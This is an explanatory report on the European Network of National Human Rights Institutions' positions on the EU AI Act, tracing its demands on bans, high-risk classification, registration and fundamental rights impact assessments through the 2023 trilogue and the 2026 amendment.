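# ENNHRI's positions on the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the final law

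## ENNHRI, its statements and the making of the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, sets strict conditions for others that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights (those in the EU Charter), and leaves most AI systems largely unregulated. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) tried to change the text while EU legislators were negotiating it. It wanted wider bans, a test for high-risk systems that companies could not apply to themselves, and a duty for organisations using such systems to assess the effect on people's rights. It also wanted a right to complain and oversight involving independent public bodies.

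ENNHRI set out these demands chiefly in two 2023 papers, its own Common Position and a Joint Statement with Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Both networks returned to the subject in 2026, when the EU amended the law before most of it had begun to apply.

### The institutions behind the network

A national human rights institution (NHRI) is a public body that a state sets up, by constitution or law, to promote and protect human rights in its country. The state funds it, but the government does not direct it. ENNHRI's *Promoting and protecting human rights across wider Europe* defines NHRIs as "state-mandated bodies, independent of government". Their form varies by country. France has a consultative commission, the CNCDH, founded in 1947, while Croatia has an ombudswoman, Tena Šimonović Einwalter, whom ENNHRI's members elected chair of the network on 4 November 2026. ENNHRI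 (2025) reported nearly 50 member institutions, from inside and outside the EU.

An NHRI may take the same position as a campaign group on a given point, but their legal status differs. Amnesty International (2023), for example, called for the same "objective" classification of high-risk systems as ENNHRI. In a submission on a separate treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, ENNHRI and Equinet (2023) noted that states had created their members as part of the public institutional infrastructure. Many of these bodies handle complaints or go to court, and all have a legal mandate to speak.

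That status gives their views on enforcement some weight, since they do some of the enforcing. It also gives them a stake, because several of the demands that follow would give NHRIs and equality bodies new powers, or money to exercise them. The network also registers like any other organisation seeking to influence EU policy. LobbyFacts' *European Network of National Human Rights Institutions* dates its entry in the EU Transparency Register to May 2015 and lists the equivalent of eight full-time staff on that work.

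The Paris Principles, the UN standards that the General Assembly endorsed in 1993, distinguish NHRIs from other public human rights agencies. Equinet and ENNHRI summarised them in a statement that the Dutch NHRI, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2026), passed on to the Dutch senate. An institution must be independent, have a broad mandate covering all human rights, and be free to take up any rights issue it chooses. It must report every year on the situation in its country and cooperate with others at home and abroad, including civil society. A committee of the institutions' global alliance checks each of them against these standards and accredits those that comply. The committee interprets the standards as also requiring that an NHRI be able to inspect any document it needs without prior written notice, a requirement that later became awkward for the EU.

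An equality body has a narrower job than an NHRI, which is to promote equal treatment, support victims of discrimination and monitor how far discrimination persists. EU law has long required member states to have such bodies, and two directives of 2024 added binding minimum standards for their independence, resources and powers. The two remits overlap a good deal on AI. Both cover a hiring tool that marks down women, but only the NHRI's covers a system that undermines a fair trial without disadvantaging any protected group. Equinet and ENNHRI together represent over 60 authorities in more than 40 European states, well beyond the 27 that the AI Act binds.

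### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. European Civic Forum's *After the trilogues, the EU AI Act falls short of needed guarantees* (2023) describes the scale as running from no risk to unacceptable risk. At the top, Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems, below that level, are legal but must meet the Act's heaviest requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

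A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, as with some medical devices. Or it may serve a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit decisions or law enforcement. Nearly all of ENNHRI's argument about high-risk systems concerns the Annex III uses. Systems that are neither banned nor high-risk face lighter duties at most, chiefly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with synthetic content.

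The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are still called foundation models in the 2023 papers. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these models. National market surveillance authorities, a type of regulator taken from product safety law, enforce the rules for most other systems.

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, called a "user" in the early drafts, uses the system in a professional capacity. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that buys it is a deployer. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems fall on providers, although deployers make the decisions that directly affect people, and ENNHRI pushed hard for lawmakers to address this gap.

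Article numbers changed between the drafts and the final law. For example, the provision on access to documents that the 2023 papers cite as Article 64 is now Article 77, and their Article 65 is now Article 79.

### From proposal to law

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Council, where national governments sit, and the directly elected Parliament then each adopt a position. The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* records that the Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. The two legislators and the Commission then had to work out a single text in a closed negotiation called the trilogue.

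ENNHRI's documented positions on the AI Act date from 2023, two years after the Commission proposed it. ENNHRI had earlier answered the consultation on the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which preceded the proposal and contained no draft law. According to the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Human rights by design* (2023), it then devoted its 2022 training academy to AI and set up a working group of NHRIs on the subject in October of that year. But when ENNHRI listed its own positions on the Act in 2025, it included only the White Paper submission and the two papers of 2023. The list it drew up with Equinet in 2026 also has nothing on the Act from 2021 or 2022. ENNHRI may have written a letter that it didn't list, but on the current record, its claim to have called for safeguards "since the conception of the AI Act" relies heavily on the White Paper submission.

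Other equality and human rights bodies acted sooner than ENNHRI. Equinet welcomed the proposal in its feedback to the Commission but found the parts on monitoring, compliance and enforcement too weak to detect or remedy discrimination. The CNCDH adopted an opinion with 19 recommendations in April 2022, as ActuIA reported. ENNHRI seems to have put much of its early effort into the Council of Europe's convention. It had observer status on the drafting committee and attended regularly.

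ENNHRI published its Common Position after the Council and the Parliament had both fixed their negotiating mandates, so the paper could have influenced only the points still open in the trilogue.

### The papers of 2023

The Common Position came first, and ENNHRI issued it alone. The network's website stores it in a folder for September 2023, which gives the month but not the day. The tone was friendly: ENNHRI welcomed "the upcoming adoption" of the Act and called it "an ambitious piece of legislation", then recommended ways to strengthen its protection of fundamental rights. ENNHRI did not ask in that opening for the proposal to be withdrawn or rewritten from the start.

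The Joint Statement bears no date either. It quotes an opinion that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, issued on 23 October 2023, so it was written no earlier than that, and the file sits in ENNHRI's folder for November. In its announcement, Equinet said that it and ENNHRI wrote the statement because the trilogue had "partially fallen short" on equality and fundamental rights. The two networks addressed the Parliament and the Council at what they called a "decisive point" in the negotiations.

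They were right about the timing. In a paper preparing for the fifth trilogue, the Council of the EU (2023) listed twelve topics that still needed political agreement in the first part of the agenda alone. National representatives were due to confirm their mandate on 29 November.

The Equinet and ENNHRI text has seven headings, in this order:

1. legal protection for high-risk systems, meaning how the law classifies them
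2. cooperation between the Act's enforcers and the existing equality and human rights bodies
3. individual and collective redress
4. safeguards for foundation models
5. fundamental rights impact assessments by deployers
6. a ban on biometric and surveillance practices that risk discrimination
7. a separate ban on predictive policing

A shorter companion paper, Equinet's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement*, presents the same seven points in a form negotiators could use. For each point, it gives a problem, a recommendation and a rationale, often with the number of the draft article to amend.

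On most of these points ENNHRI agreed with the Parliament or went further. The two networks asked for the Parliament's version of impact assessments, and on biometrics they objected to exceptions that had appeared in the compromises between the legislators. On classification, however, they wanted the Commission's original 2021 rule, under which every system with a listed use counted as high-risk. As Amnesty International pointed out, both the Council and the Parliament had since let developers decide for themselves whether a system was high-risk. Neither legislator therefore supported ENNHRI's demand, though ENNHRI could cite a critical opinion from the Parliament's own legal service.

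The Joint Statement also missed the best time to influence the negotiations on classification. The Council of the EU (2023) had put classification on the agenda of the third trilogue, for which national representatives were to confirm their mandate on 29 September. The statement came at least three weeks later.

The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December 2023, as ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reported. The European Civic Forum, a campaigning network, published a disappointed response within a week. ENNHRI's later lists contain no reaction to the deal. The closest is its April 2025 statement, which welcomed the inclusion of impact assessments in the final law and gave the Commission ten recommendations for making them work. By then the Act, dated 13 June 2024, had been in force since 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions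 had applied since 2 February 2025. Most other obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

### The amendment of 2026

Pingen (2026) reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that the Commission tabled a Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, a bill to simplify the Act and reduce burdens on business. A companion bill covered data law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

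Equinet and ENNHRI answered both bills in a joint statement of 12 March 2026, again addressed to the co-legislators. They first objected that the Commission had carried out no impact assessment, on the ground that the changes were "technical". They then made eight recommendations, three of them on the GDPR. The other five, on the AI Act, were to keep the public registration of systems that providers had declared not to be high-risk, to leave the powers of rights authorities under Article 77 intact, to keep the original timetable for high-risk systems, to allow the use of sensitive personal data to counter bias only where strictly necessary, and to keep companies responsible for their staff's understanding of AI.

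The College voor de Rechten van de Mens sent the statement to the Dutch senate the next day, before a meeting with ministers on the country's negotiating position. In April, campaign groups cited it in EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026).

The timetable was the broadest of the five disputes. The Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk rules until it could confirm that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The reasoning was that companies could hardly comply with requirements whose technical details had not been written. Equinet and ENNHRI replied that the standards were voluntary, that the legal duties did not depend on them, and that the Commission could have filled the gap by issuing common specifications. Their reply is legally sound, but it answers the practical complaint less well, since a small provider without a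 standard must work out for itself what, for example, adequate data governance means.

According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the legislators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, published on 24 July and in force from 27 July. The networks lost on timing, as the Commission's latest possible start dates became the actual ones. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators did drop the open-ended trigger, so it is at least clear when the duties begin.

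The networks did better on two other points, AI literacy and sensitive data. The Commission had proposed only that it and the member states should "encourage" AI literacy. The EU's amending regulation keeps a duty on providers and deployers but softens it. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original Act required them to ensure it. The legislators also extended the permission to use sensitive data to more systems and more users, but kept the condition that the use be strictly necessary. It is hard to tell how far ENNHRI influenced these outcomes, because the EU's data protection authorities had already warned against weakening the Act's safeguards in a January opinion, two months before the networks wrote, and Equinet and ENNHRI cited that opinion themselves.

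## The uses of AI that ENNHRI wanted banned

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices. For most of them, a provider may not sell the system and a deployer may not use it. A high-risk use is legal as long as the provider and deployer meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), most systems that fall under an exception to a ban count as high-risk. The uses that ENNHRI failed to get banned were therefore usually still regulated.

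A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission reads the bans narrowly, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public authorities, which weakens the deterrent for the police, the main users of several of these systems.

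ENNHRI wanted bans on live and retrospective biometric identification in public, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, mass scraping of facial images, predictive policing, risk assessment in asylum and criminal justice, and forecasts used to stop migration. Article 5 bans most of these in some form, but generally more narrowly than ENNHRI had asked.

### Identifying people in public

Remote biometric identification means comparing people's faces, voices or gait with a database to find out who they are, without their active involvement. It is live if the system finds a match almost immediately, and retrospective if someone searches the recording after the people have left. Checking a traveller's face against their own passport is verification, which the ban does not cover.

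The Act bans only live identification, and only when the police do it or someone does it for them. Article 5(1)(h), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, leaves the police three purposes:

1. searching for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
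2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
3. finding or identifying someone suspected of a crime listed in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Such use remains fully banned in any country that has not passed a law permitting it. Where a law permits it, the police must still assess the impact on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start using the system before they have authorisation, but must apply for it within 24 hours.

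Burglary is not on the Annex II list, so in one of the European Commission's examples the police may not use live identification to find a suspected burglar, even with eyewitness descriptions and a defined search area. The ban does not cover private use, so a shopping centre can look for shoplifters on its own account without breaching the ban, but the same search on behalf of the police is illegal. Data protection law may still stop the shopping centre, as it stopped a Dutch supermarket.

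Governments had pushed from the start to give police more leeway. In a 2021 progress report quoted in Statewatch's *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance by law enforcement*, the Council's Slovenian presidency noted that the text now extended the purposes for which police could use live identification and allowed others to use it on their behalf. The Council's summary of its 2022 position, in Futurium's *Council of EU*, justifies such use by saying that the text set out the aims for which it was "strictly necessary". eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that governments changed the policing rules to reflect the particular nature of police work.

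Recital 33 of the final Act gives a fuller version of this reasoning, under which a use that is strictly necessary for a substantial public interest can outweigh the risk to rights. The argument is clearest when police are looking for a kidnapped child who they believe is being moved by car. Commentators disagreed about the result. The legal article *Remote Biometric Identification* concludes that the Commission and the Council had balanced policing and rights but the Parliament had not, while CDT Europe, a digital rights group, thought the Council had weakened the ban.

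Equinet and ENNHRI objected to the exceptions on the basis of Article 52(1) of the EU Charter, which allows a limit on a fundamental right only if the limit is set by law, is necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serves a recognised public interest or protects the rights of others. Scanning everyone who crosses a square limits everyone's privacy, so whoever wants to do it has to show that it works. The two networks said there was no "compelling evidence" that these uses supported public order or national security. If they were right, the exceptions were unnecessary and did not meet the requirements of Article 52(1).

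The argument correctly places the burden of proof on the state that wants to limit the right. Its weakness is that the networks cited evidence only of harm. They pointed to work by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and by French and Dutch institutions, and the Dutch example concerned anti-cheating software, not police cameras. They cited nothing on how often live identification finds the person the police are looking for, so a government that believed its own police on that point had little reason to change its position.

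The Act partly answers the objection by applying the Charter test case by case. The authorising body must find, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. That may prevent a badly justified search, but it doesn't show whether the technology works in general. The annual reports may not show this either, because the only figures the Act specifically requires in them are the number of authorisation decisions and their results.

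ENNHRI did not get the ban it wanted on retrospective identification. According to a campaigners' statement published by EUbusiness, the Parliament's text of June 2023 prohibited all live uses and most retrospective ones. The final Act treats retrospective uses as high-risk instead. Under Article 26(10), the police need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are making a first identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. The 2026 amendment postponed these safeguards along with the other high-risk rules.

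One of the European Commission's examples illustrates ENNHRI's concern. In it, the police identify the organiser of an unannounced protest by comparing street footage with photographs from social media. Article 5 does not prohibit this, although the Commission took the facts from *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found such use disproportionate. The Commission doubts that the search would be strictly necessary. A protester in the EU could therefore probably win in court, but only after the search had taken place.

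### Emotions, sensitive traits and scraped faces

Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or a voice. Article 5(1)(f) bans them at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act allows them but classes them as high-risk. For example, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees', and the police may scan a football crowd for aggression.

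The networks' complaint about missing evidence is much stronger for emotion recognition than for live identification, because the legislators partly agreed with it. In Recital 44 of the Act, they cited "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They confined the ban to work and education because of the imbalance of power between employers and staff, or schools and students. But a suspect in a police interview or an asylum seeker at a border is hardly in a stronger position than an employee, and the systems have no better scientific basis in those settings.

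Biometric categorisation assigns people to groups based on their bodies or behaviour. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that do this to individuals to infer their race, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, or religious, philosophical or political views. The list does not include age, gender or disability. The European Commission also says that inferring someone's race from their voice is illegal, but sorting people by skin colour is not. This is an awkward distinction for an equality body because skin colour can easily serve as a proxy for race.

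The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the police may categorise biometric data. Both have legitimate uses, such as checking that training data represent all groups equally or identifying victims in child abuse images. Equinet and ENNHRI nevertheless objected to exemptions of this kind, on the same Charter grounds as for live identification.

Equinet and ENNHRI's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards* (2023) proposed specific changes on most points, but on biometrics it recommended only that all uses posing unacceptable risks "should be prohibited". This offered little to the trilogue negotiators, who did not dispute that principle but disagreed about which uses posed such risks.

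ENNHRI came closest to getting what it wanted on scraping. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage, with no exception for the police. The ban does not cover voice samples or searches for particular people. Databases built before February 2025 and not expanded in this way since then fall under data protection law instead.

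### Predictive policing

In late 2023, the negotiators were considering whether to cover predictive policing under the ban on social scoring. Equinet and ENNHRI objected that this would cover only interventions based on a "solely automated" prediction. They wanted a separate ban for both criminal and administrative offences. The Parliament had voted for a ban of roughly that scope in June.

They argue that police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it occurred, so a system trained on them will tend to give higher scores to groups that the police already watch closely. An officer who checks a score may approve one they would never have reached alone, because people tend to defer to a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. The police then watch the group even more closely. A ban that stops applying once a human confirms the prediction would therefore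 fail to prevent most of the harm.

Each step is plausible, and the European Commission accepts the first, noting that historical crime data may perpetuate or even reinforce bias. The step about the officer is an empirical claim, but the networks' statement cites no study to support it. How far officers defer to the system presumably depends on their training, their workload and what it shows them. If human review can't be trusted with a crime score, it is also hard to see why it should be trusted with a hiring or credit score, where the Act relies on human oversight.

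The networks' other argument, which is specific to policing, is that judging people by predictions undermines the presumption of innocence and the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. These rights would be at stake even if the system were unbiased and the officer fully alert.

Article 5(1)(d) contains the separate ban the networks wanted. It forbids assessing the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The text still uses the word "solely", but now to describe what the prediction is based on rather than the absence of a human. This partly meets the objection about automation bias.

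Take a tool that gives named residents of a district a score for the risk that they will commit burglary, with an officer reviewing each score before anyone acts on it. The outcome depends on what goes into the score:

- **Personal traits only.** If the tool uses age, address, debts and family circumstances, it is very probably illegal. The European Commission takes this view of a system that predicts crimes from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The officer's review does not save the tool, because there are no facts linking the person to a burglary.
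- **An existing suspicion.** Suppose a witness saw a man leaving a burgled house, and a camera recorded his car in the same street. If an officer suspects him on those facts and the tool helps to assess his involvement, it is legal and high-risk.
- **Past convictions.** This case is less clear. In an example about early release from prison, the Commission treats facts about past offences as objective. Yet an old conviction is not obviously linked to a burglary that nobody has committed. The Commission says only that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful", and leaves the rest to case-by-case assessment.

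A provider therefore has a reason to add a few facts to a profile and argue that the score is no longer based on profiling alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the provision does not ban all crime prediction.

The ban doesn't cover maps that score streets instead of people, and Annex III doesn't list them as high-risk. If a street's score is used to score a resident, the European Commission treats the system as one that assesses individuals. But a map that names no one can still lead police to patrol the same neighbourhoods repeatedly, which is much the same over-policing that the networks described.

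The ban also excludes administrative offences, because prosecuting them is considered to intrude less on people's rights. A tax authority may not use a profile based on double nationality, place of birth and number of children to look for criminal fraud. If it is looking only for non-criminal irregularities, Article 5(1)(d) does not apply, though the social scoring ban might. To decide whether an offence is criminal, EU courts consider its nature and the severity of the penalty as well as its classification in national law.

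ENNHRI's call for a ban on risk assessment in criminal justice largely failed for the same reason as its broader demand on policing. The Commission's examples of systems it considers legal include one that helps a judge decide on pre-trial detention, using factors such as age group, income and employment status. The judge must have valid grounds for detention apart from the score, but automation bias could still lead the judge to let the score tip the decision.

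### Migration, borders and secrecy

The final Act contains no ban specific to asylum seekers and migrants. The ban in Article 5(1)(d) concerns criminal offences, so it does not generally cover scoring the risk that a visa applicant will overstay. Annex III's list of high-risk systems instead includes those that assess the security, health or irregular migration risk posed by people entering the EU, and those that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. The social scoring ban also has limited effect in migration decisions. The European Commission considers that authorities may use data on people's behaviour in a refugee camp when deciding on resettlement, if they follow migration law and treat people proportionately.

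A forecast of how many migrants will reach a border, and where, can help a government prepare shelter or turn people back. ENNHRI wanted to ban forecasts made to turn people back, but Article 5's list of banned uses does not mention migration forecasts, and Annex III does not list them as high-risk.

The ban on live identification also does not apply in border control areas, because the Act does not count them as publicly accessible. It does apply on the street leading to a border crossing and in the public parts of an airport. EU agencies, such as the border agency Frontex and the police agency Europol, must comply with the Act.

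ENNHRI's related demands on police and border authorities fared unevenly:

- **Human oversight.** Article 14(5) requires two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. These are the areas in which a false match can do the most damage.
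- **Public registration.** Police, migration and border authorities' high-risk systems go into a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Secrecy about a live investigation is easy to defend, but it's harder to see why a city should not know that its police use a particular type of system.
- **Migration databases.** The Commission's 2021 proposal would have left AI components already in the EU's large databases, such as those for visas and asylum seekers' fingerprints, largely outside the Act. The 2024 law brought them in but gave those in service before August 2027 until the end of 2030 to comply. The bans have applied to them since February 2025.
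- **Foreign police.** Article 2(4) exempts authorities outside the EU that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation, provided that their country offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. An EU authority that uses the results remains responsible for complying with EU law.

The Act separately excludes uses of AI for national security, including those by private contractors, as the Council had sought. An intelligence agency may use live face recognition without regard to Article 5 if it does so exclusively for national security. The police cannot claim the exclusion for ordinary law enforcement, and a company that sells one system for both purposes must comply with the Act. The reach of the exclusion therefore depends largely on how honestly a government describes the purpose of a system.

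### The bans added in 2026

The 2026 amending regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. According to Osborne Clarke's text, providers break the law if they design a system to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes and they have not built in adequate safeguards. Deployers are liable only if they use a system to produce such material.

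ENNHRI did not demand either ban in 2023, and it and Equinet did not recommend either one in March 2026. The legislators left the wording of the older bans on biometrics and crime prediction unchanged.

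## High-risk classification and fundamental rights impact assessments

The AI Act classifies most of the uses that ENNHRI failed to get banned as high-risk, so it matters a great deal which systems fall into that category. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated any use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The list included the monitoring of students, as Aszódi noted in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023).

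Both legislators then loosened the rule. The Council exempted systems that were "purely accessory". Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now criticised this change in Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre*. The Parliament let a provider argue that its system posed no significant risk, but the provider had to notify a national authority, which had three months to object.

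### Who decides what is high-risk

Equinet and ENNHRI objected that a provider usually lacks the knowledge to judge a risk to equality or other rights. The provider also benefits from judging the risk to be low, because its system then escapes the heavier requirements. The law also becomes unpredictable, because nobody else can foresee how a provider will decide.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and reported that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically (FRA, 2025). Interviews can't show how common this problem is, but they support the networks' point about expertise. They are less helpful to ENNHRI's other main demand, that deployers should assess the impact on rights themselves, because the interviewees included deployers.

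The argument about incentives hardly needs a study to support it, but its strength depends on how likely providers are to be caught. A market surveillance authority can re-examine a system that its provider has exempted, and a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules faces a fine. These measures deter misclassification only if the authority knows the system exists.

The networks had a point about predictability but overstated the contrast, because a list's scope is also unclear in places. It is debatable, for example, whether a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about a vacancy is a recruitment system. The exemption adds a second judgement to that one.

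The case for an exemption is that Annex III classifies systems by area of use, not by the task they perform. A program that removes duplicate job applications does not affect anyone's chances of getting the job. Under the original rule, its maker would arguably have needed the same risk management, documentation and conformity assessment as the maker of a program that ranks the applicants. The networks' joint papers of 2023 do not address this objection. The Parliament's version offered a compromise in which an authority would have checked the provider's judgement, but the networks asked for a return to the 2021 text instead.

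The final Article 6(3) keeps the exemption and drops the notification. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider must rely on at least one of four conditions, which Recital 53 of the Act illustrates:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or detecting duplicates.
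2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is a check on whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or translating files.

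A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever condition the provider invokes. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their work performance, finances, health or behaviour. This rule removes much of what ENNHRI feared, because tools that score individuals nearly always profile them. The difficult cases are tools that influence a decision without scoring anyone. For example, a tool that translates an asylum seeker's statement could make the applicant seem to be lying by getting a date wrong, even though translation looks preparatory.

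It is also unclear whether meeting one condition is enough to exempt a system from high-risk classification. The second sentence of Article 6(3) suggests that it is, while the first refers to significant risk and material influence. CDT Europe wants the Commission to settle the matter. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, CDT Europe argues that a system that materially influences decisions should stay high-risk even if it appears to meet a condition.

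Under Article 6(4), a provider that exempts its system must document its reasons before selling the system or putting it into service, and give that documentation to national authorities on request. No authority has to approve the exemption first. On this point, the final law is further from ENNHRI's position than the Parliament's draft was.

### The public register

ENNHRI wanted a wider public register than the one the Commission proposed in 2021, which would have recorded high-risk systems and their providers but not the organisations using them. Article 49 of the final Act partly meets this request. Providers must register high-risk systems with a listed use and those they have exempted under Article 6(3). Public authorities must register their own use of a high-risk system, but private deployers need not. A job applicant could therefore find out from the register that a particular CV-ranking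 product exists, but not which companies use it.

The Commission runs the database under Article 71, and anyone may search it except the section for police, migration and border systems. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, go into national registers.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the duty to register exempted systems, mainly to cut costs. Equinet and ENNHRI objected in a statement reproduced in the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). They argued that without registration, affected people and rights authorities would find it almost impossible to check whether providers were using the exemption lawfully. They also doubted the savings, since the paperwork was light and EU law already required stricter registration for medical devices and electrical equipment.

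This was one of ENNHRI's better arguments. The Commission's proposal would have kept the duty to document an exemption, but an authority cannot request documents about a system it does not know exists. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine campaign groups, made the same point.

Providers must still register systems that they consider not to be high-risk under Article 6(3). The amending regulation, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Articles 6(3), 6(4), 49 and 71 unchanged and deletes only points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B. Point 7 required a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was available. The entry must still give the provider's name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition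 in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies.

EDRi described this as removing the reasons for the exemption, which is slightly too strong, because the public can still see the condition. But the condition alone doesn't reveal much. An equality body in Lisbon might find a recruitment tool whose provider has ticked "preparatory task", but the entry would not show what the tool prepares, beyond its stated purpose, or whether anyone sells it in Portugal. The networks cannot claim sole credit for the rescue, since the campaign groups had lobbied hard for the same result.

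### What the impact assessment adds

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a deployer's written analysis, completed before first use, of how a high-risk system may affect people's rights. The provider has already had to manage risks, including risks to rights, but only for the product in general. It may not know whether a hospital or a housing association will buy the system, or how staff there will use its output.

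Equinet and ENNHRI compared this with product safety, where goods have passed checks during development and then injured people when used. They also cited the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that a provider's assessment might not match the risks at deployment. Equinet also noted that people generally enforce the right to non-discrimination against the organisation using a system, and that equality bodies need evidence of the system's effects to do so.

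The GDPR separately requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. This assessment covers all rights in principle, but according to EDRi, most organisations concentrate on data security. Some harms also come from the automation itself or from data that are not personal. For example, a council that allocates home inspections using statistics about streets could neglect disabled residents without mishandling any personal data.

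ENNHRI wanted some form of assessment for every AI system, with a light version for those below the high-risk level. Together with Equinet, it asked that both public and private deployers repeat the assessment periodically and consult rights bodies and civil society. ENNHRI (2025) later called for the findings to be published in public registers, arguing that people cannot challenge a decision effectively without the necessary information.

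During the trilogue, one idea was to exempt companies from the assessments because the proposed Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive would already make them look for human rights harms. Equinet and ENNHRI rejected this because the directive required companies to collect less information than the Parliament's draft of the AI Act did, so businesses would have faced a weaker standard than public bodies. The directive adopted in 2024 covers only very large companies, so with the exemption, most private employers would have had no assessment duty under either law.

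### From the Parliament's draft to Article 27

The networks asked negotiators to adopt the model in the Parliament's draft Article 29a. The final duty, in Article 27, is narrower in most respects.

| Element | ENNHRI's demand | Parliament's draft Article 29a | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems, with a light assessment below high-risk | High-risk systems with a listed use, except critical infrastructure | Same as the Parliament's draft |
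| Deployers | Public and private | Public and private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Content | Detailed and prescriptive | Purpose, place and duration of use, affected groups, compliance with rights law, effects on rights and the environment, mitigation plan, governance | Process, duration and frequency of use, affected groups, specific risks of harm, human oversight, response if harm occurs |
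| Harm without a remedy | Do not deploy | Do not deploy if no mitigation plan is possible | No express rule |
| Repetition | Periodic | New assessment if the original criteria no longer hold | Update if the deployer considers something out of date |
| Consultation | Affected groups, rights bodies and civil society | Affected groups and public bodies, with six weeks to reply; optional for small companies | No duty, only encouragement in Recital 96 |
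| Publication | Findings in a public register | Summary from public authorities and large digital "gatekeepers" | Summary from public authorities |

The most serious loss in the final law is probably the Parliament's draft rule that a deployer must not use a system if it could not work out how to mitigate the harm. Under Article 27, a deployer can record that a system may disadvantage disabled applicants, describe how it will handle their complaints, notify the market surveillance authority and start using the system, although discrimination law may still forbid this.

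In 2025, ENNHRI again pursued some of its unmet demands through the questionnaire that the AI Office must write for deployers. It wanted the questionnaire to begin with "zero questions", taken from a Council of Europe method, on whether AI is the right solution and what would happen without it. It cited Rotterdam, where such an assessment led to the conclusion that the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts about its transparency and legality. The Act defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, but ENNHRI wanted severity to count for more, so that a rare but grave harm would still take priority.

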